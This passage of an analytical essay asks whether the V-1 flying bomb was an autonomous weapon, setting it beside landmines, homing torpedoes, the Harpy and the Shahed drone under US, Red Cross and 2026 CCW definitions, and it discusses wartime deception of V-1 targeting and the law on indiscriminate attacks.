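The Chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which seems to set apart weapons whose targets people have already chosen. It means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. It does not cover a category of targets within which the system determines what to attack, so a weapon that works that way stays within the characterisation. London fits neither description well. German planners had determined it, but a city contains many things and is hardly a group of targets like a column of tanks, and the V-1 did not determine what to attack within it.

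It is uncertain how long the wording will last. ICRC (2026) urged states in August not to weaken the paragraph, while Türkiye accepted it as a description that would not constrain anyone later. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the convention's Review Conference agreed in November 2026 to "elaborate" an international instrument on these weapons over the next two years. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference did not commit states to binding rules.

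### The V-1 beside four other weapons

The table compares the V-1 with four weapons that do respond to their targets. Scharre treats the Harpy and the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile as autonomous, and Lundgren and Wood place landmines under the standard view. Most of the other classifications are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| | V-1 | Landmine | Homing torpedo | Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile | Harpy |
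|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target | People pick a city; no one picks the building | People pick the site; whoever triggers it is hit | Crew picks a ship or convoy; torpedo follows the noise | Crew picks a search area; missile picks the ship | Crew picks a search area; munition picks the radar |
| What it senses | Its own heading, height and distance flown | Pressure, in simple types | Propeller noise | Radar signals from ships | Radar signals from air defences |
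| Recall after launch or laying | No | No | No | No | No |
| US directive | Not autonomous | Fits the wording, but the directive excludes mines | Usually semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Red Cross | Not autonomous | Autonomous, in a rudimentary way | Arguable | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| British test of 2017 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
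| Taddeo and Blanchard | Depends on "agent" | Depends on "agent" | Depends on "agent" | Probably autonomous | Probably autonomous |
| CCW, 2026 | Outside | Arguable | Outside if people chose the ship | Inside | Inside |

None of the five can be recalled, so recall doesn't distinguish them. Complexity doesn't either. A pressure mine is little more than a plate and a detonator, while the V-1 had a full autopilot. But the mine detonates only when something heavy enough presses on it, so it responds to its victim in a small way, which the V-1 could not do.

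### Whether the V-1 selected what it hit

People chose London as the target, and the V-1 itself made no choices. But no person chose the particular building that a V-1 destroyed, and the decisions made on the ground did not settle where it would hit. The dispute is over whether something that happened during the flight should be called "selection".

Sari (2026) offers the best material for arguing that the V-1 selected its targets. Sari describes target selection as a progressive narrowing, in which people apply one criterion after another to a large set of possible targets until few remain. People do some of this work even with a truly autonomous weapon. In the case of the V-1, German planners narrowed the possibilities from England to London, and then to an aiming point presumed to be Tower Bridge. The weapon was too inaccurate for them to go further. The rest of the narrowing, from a city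 of millions to one house, took place in flight. A lottery machine selects a winner without using any information about the players, so perhaps the V-1 selected a house in the same sense.

A simple test suggests that the V-1 did not select its target. If a hospital and a tank factory had swapped places, with the wind, engine and settings unchanged, the V-1 would have come down on the same spot and hit the other building. If a quiet ship and a loud one swapped places, an acoustic homing torpedo would change course. The torpedo's course depends on a property of the ships, and a weapon needs at least that kind of dependence to be reasonably described as "selecting a target".

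The lottery comparison also has a weakness. Lottery organisers build the machine to produce a random result and agree beforehand to treat that result as the choice. The V-1's designers built it to reach a set point, and wind, engine trouble and compass error caused its scatter. If they had added a device that varied the distance setting at random, to spread the bombs over the city, the case for saying that the machine made a selection would be stronger, but it would still have selected only a distance, without any information about what stood there.

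If a miss counted as the weapon selecting a target, every stray shell and every unguided bomb dropped through cloud would also be an autonomous weapon. The least accurate weapons would be the most autonomous, and giving a V-1 a better compass would make it less autonomous. People who worry about autonomous weapons do not use the term this way.

A flying bomb that fell on a suburban street had missed its aiming point badly, but it had still hit London, which was all its users could realistically expect. By the 30 km standard of the German long-range trials, it was a success. The result therefore wasn't "only error" either, because an error is a departure from what somebody wanted.

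Sari proposes that definitions focus on how the operator and the system divide the task of selecting targets. This works well for the Harpy, whose crew chooses the area while the munition chooses the radar. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* uses a similar division to discuss the duty to verify a target. All the checks can be completed before launch when a person preselects the target, but some cannot when the system selects it.

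The V-1's users chose the city it was aimed at, so it is not an autonomous weapon under any definition that requires the machine to choose its target. But neither the users nor the bomb picked out a particular person or object to hit, a step Sari calls the "individuation of the target".

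## Whether control over effects matters more than target selection

Most definitions of autonomous weapons exclude the V-1 because it did not choose its target. One response, the "effects view", is that the V-1 was objectionable because its users fired explosives at a populated area without controlling where they landed, and that it would have been just as objectionable if a computer had picked London. The "selection view" behind most definitions is that the danger lies in letting a machine decide what to attack.

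The damage caused by V-1s supports the view that control over effects matters more than target selection. V-1s killed 6,184 civilians in the United Kingdom and seriously injured 17,981, according to *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*, an appendix to the British official history hosted online by the HyperWar Foundation. About nine-tenths of these casualties were in the London region. The figures exclude service personnel and all casualties in Belgium. That is roughly six deaths for every ten bombs launched at England, or a little over two for each bomb that reached London. Damage to houses was far more widespread. Time's *The Score for Robots* reported 211 deaths in Croydon, the worst-hit district, where V-1s damaged or destroyed 75 percent of the houses.

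### What the Germans controlled

The V-1's inaccuracy was partly a German choice. According to the British official history, the German Air Ministry asked the engine firm Argus in 1939 for a missile with a range of about 350 miles to attack purely military targets. The designs Argus offered could hardly have been accurate enough, and the ministry shelved the scheme, perhaps partly for that reason. It revived the project in 1942, after the British bombing of Lübeck led Hitler to order "terror attacks" on British cities, which required less accuracy than hitting a factory.

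Commanders also decided when to fire and how many bombs to launch. Their orders for the night of 12 June 1944 called for a salvo to reach London at 11.40 p.m., followed by "harassing fire" until 4.45 a.m., about 500 bombs in all. The crews launched only ten. Four reached England, and one of these killed six people at Bethnal Green. The corps staff then stopped all launches until it knew what had gone wrong. When firing resumed on 15 June, according to the official history, crews launched 244 bombs at London by noon the next day and about 50 more at the Southampton area. One bomb strayed as far as Norfolk.

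Crews could also change the settings for later launches if they learned where earlier bombs had landed. Some V-1s carried radio transmitters for this purpose, so that stations on the coast could take bearings on the signal. Wartime sources disagree about how many did, and the share may have varied. The U.S. Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, whose analysts worked from wreckage, put it at about one in twenty, while *Time*, relying on a British ministry's account, said one in ten.

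Even transmitters on only one bomb in twenty could have been useful. Suppose the bombs scattered along their line of flight with a standard deviation of 10 km, which roughly fits Evans and Delaney's finding that half of them fell within 12.5 km of Tower Bridge. The average impact point of *n* tracked bombs is then uncertain by about 10/√*n* km. About 12 of the 244 bombs of 15 and 16 June would have carried transmitters, so the uncertainty would have been 2.9 km. Bombs from France fell on average 5.6 km south of the bridge, so a dozen good plots could have suggested that the fire was falling short. Longer distance settings would have moved the whole pattern north without narrowing it, and any single bomb could still have landed 10 km from its aiming point.

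The Germans therefore had some control between flights and none during one.

### How Britain interfered with the corrections

British intelligence set out to distort the reports that the Germans used to judge their aim. It controlled Germany's spies in Britain, and the Germans were asking them where the bombs fell. John Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised these double agents, describes the plan in *The Double-Cross System*. Most bombs were landing two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. The agents would exaggerate the number that fell to the north and west of London and keep quiet, where they could, about those in the south and east, so that the Germans would think they were overshooting and shorten the range further.

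The agents' false reports had to fit what the Germans could check. Masterman explains that if a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, it was useless to report that it had hit a cinema in Islington, because the truth would soon reach Germany. London's evening papers endangered the scheme by printing maps of where bombs had fallen. The Germans also trusted a source called Ostro, whom the British did not control and whose reports were almost entirely false. Masterman's colleagues mapped the locations Ostro reported, calculated the average point of impact, and had their own agents send reports that would move the average back to where they wanted it.

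The radio plots could have exposed the deception. *Double Cross System* (2011), a blog post on The Daily Omnivore, says the plots did show that bombs were falling short, but the Germans preferred to believe their agents. It also says that around 22 June the agents reported only one impact in seven south of the Thames, when the true share was three in four. A blog post is weak evidence for German decisions, though Masterman confirms that the British worried about this kind of independent check.

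The agents' false reports probably did more to discourage the Germans from correcting the V-1's aim than to make the bombs fall short. More than two-thirds of the bombs that reached Greater London on 15 and 16 June, before the reports could have had much effect, fell south of the river. Masterman's judgement that the deception was a triumph that made the Germans shorten their range "considerably" is therefore doubtful for the V-1. His clearest evidence that the point of impact moved concerns the V-2, the German ballistic missile. Its average point of impact shifted east by about two miles a week in early 1945, after agents had reported real impacts in central London but given them the times of rockets that fell short.

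He also says the agents helped save "many thousands of lives". That figure comes from a scientist who estimated how many more people would have died if the average point of impact had been five miles further west each week. The scientist knew nothing of the agents and attributed the error to German miscalculation. The estimate does not separate the V-1 from the V-2, which together killed 8,938 civilians in Britain.

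The Cabinet had at first rejected the plan because it did not want "any direct degree of responsibility" for where the bombs fell. The military chiefs tried again and got grudging approval in mid-August, about two weeks before crews launched the last V-1 from the French ramps. The historian Ben Macintyre, quoted in the local news article *Did MI5 Make More Flying Bombs Land on Putney?*, says that MI5 destroyed the messages because it feared how south Londoners would react.

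This argument in the Cabinet supports the view that control over effects matters more than target selection. British ministers had not launched the bombs or chosen London as the target, yet they thought that influencing where the bombs fell would make them partly responsible for the deaths.

One weakness of that view is that control over effects protects civilians only when the people who have it are trying to spare them. In the same episode, the British wanted the Germans to have less control over where V-1s landed, because a better-aimed bomb would have fallen in a more crowded district. Hitler had ordered terror attacks, and a more accurate V-1 would have served that order better.

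### The law on indiscriminate attacks

The law of war deals with both problems, the weapon that nobody can aim and the user who doesn't care where it lands. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bans indiscriminate attacks and describes three kinds:

- attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective;
- attacks with a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective;
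- attacks with a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires.

States adopted the Protocol 32 years after the war, so it did not bind anyone who fired a V-1. If it had applied, the attack on London would have failed the first part of the test, because the Germans aimed at the city as a whole. The next paragraph of the article confirms this by forbidding attacks that treat separate military objectives in a city as one large target. The V-1 would also fail the second part for almost any target near civilians. In August 1944 the Navy's analysts thought its inaccuracy made it "impossible to assign specific military targets as objectives", and Gruen concludes that it could not threaten military targets. The third part suits weapons such as germs, whose harm can spread after they reach the target, better than it suits the V-1, whose blast was limited in size and uncertain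 only in location.

The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol gives the V-2 as an example of a long-range missile that its users could not aim precisely enough. The same reasoning applies to the V-1, and the organisation's later study of customary law lists both among the weapons that states and others have cited as indiscriminate.

None of the three descriptions depends on whether a person or a machine selected the target. A crewed bomber dropping its bombs through cloud onto a city could break the same rule. This is good evidence that the law could describe the V-1's main fault without any concept of autonomy.

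### Stones, arrows and bullets

Nobody could recall the V-1 after launch, but this problem was not unique to it. Scharre, writing about homing missiles, argues that weapons have been "fire and forget" since the sling, and that nobody can recall a rock, an arrow or a bullet either. The same is true of a nuclear ballistic missile, which could kill more people than all the V-1s combined.

But a V-1 took far longer than a bullet to reach its target. A rifle bullet covers 400 metres in about half a second, and the person who fires it can usually see the target. A V-1 took 25 minutes to fly 150 miles at 360 mph, and its launch crew could not see London. In that time a school could fill, a train could pull into a station, or soldiers could leave a building.

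Changes in the target area during flight hardly mattered for the V-1. A person walking at 5 km/h covers about 2 km in a 25-minute flight, much less than the distance by which a typical bomb missed. The crew was also aiming at London as a whole, not at a particular building whose use might change. A recall signal would have let the Germans abandon an attack or destroy a bomb heading for Norfolk, but the remaining bombs would have been just as indiscriminate.

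Long flights matter more for accurate weapons. If a missile lands within a few metres of its set point, the main safeguard is the attacker's knowledge of what stands there, and that knowledge becomes more outdated the longer the flight lasts. Scharre's reply works for the bullet because its flight is so short, and for the V-1 because it was so inaccurate. It works less well for a modern drone that flies for hours and then hits the point its crew set.

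### Preset drones and drones that recognise targets

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia has used heavily against Ukraine. In its basic form, it flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. Unlike the V-1, it can use satellite navigation to correct for wind. At about 180 km/h, it needs more than five hours to cover 1,000 km. In 2025 Ukrainian officials reported newer versions with cameras and processors that could recognise targets, and versions with radio links that let operators send commands.

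If autonomy depends on target selection, the important change is the ability to recognise targets. A basic Shahed drone is then not autonomous, however many people it kills. A version that searched an area and picked out a vehicle would be autonomous, unless an operator had to approve the target.

Someone who holds the effects view would sort the same drones differently. The basic model might be acceptable against an isolated fuel depot but unacceptable against a block of flats, even though its guidance would be the same in both cases. Target recognition could make a drone more or less acceptable, depending on how often the software mistook a bus for a military truck. The radio link would count as an improvement because the operator could break off the attack if civilians appeared, but it would not protect the people in the flats from an operator who meant to hit them.

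The effects view fits more of these cases, but it doesn't account for objections to machines selecting targets. Suppose a drone could pick out individual soldiers by itself and never hit a civilian. Its effects would stay within the limits that the law sets for civilians, but many people would still object to letting a machine decide whom to kill. The V-1 can't be used to assess that objection because it did not select its own targets.

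### The Red Cross proposals of August 2026

The International Committee of the Red Cross combines concerns about control over effects and target selection. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to keep several rules in the group's draft report and add two more. The table shows how these rules would have applied to the V-1, although the V-1 falls outside the draft's characterisation of autonomous weapons.

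| Rule | Status in August 2026 | Effect on the V-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No use where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | In the draft | Would have banned its use against London |
| Realistic testing, and adequate predictability and reliability | In the draft | Would at least have delayed it; two-thirds of the equipped launch sites had not fired a trial shot by 12 June |
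| Human judgement and control | In the draft | Partly met before launch, not met in flight |
| No weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile represents people | Proposed addition | None |
| Use only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars | Proposed addition | Would have banned its use against any city |

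The proposed ban on targeting people would not have covered the V-1, which killed thousands of people, because it had no target profile. The ban depends on how a weapon finds its target, and it addresses drones that hunt soldiers.

Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature would have been the simplest rule to apply, because London was clearly not such an object, however accurate the V-1 was. The ICRC defends this rule with the example of a civilian bus that an army uses to carry troops and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A tank or warship is much less likely to become civilian in that time, so the rule reduces the danger of a long gap between a human decision and an explosion.

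The existing ban on indiscriminate attacks would apply to a new V-1 whether or not anyone called it autonomous. The ICRC describes the draft's rule on effects as a way of putting that ban into practice, so a state that built such a weapon today would gain little by arguing that none of the draft's rules covered it because it selects no targets.
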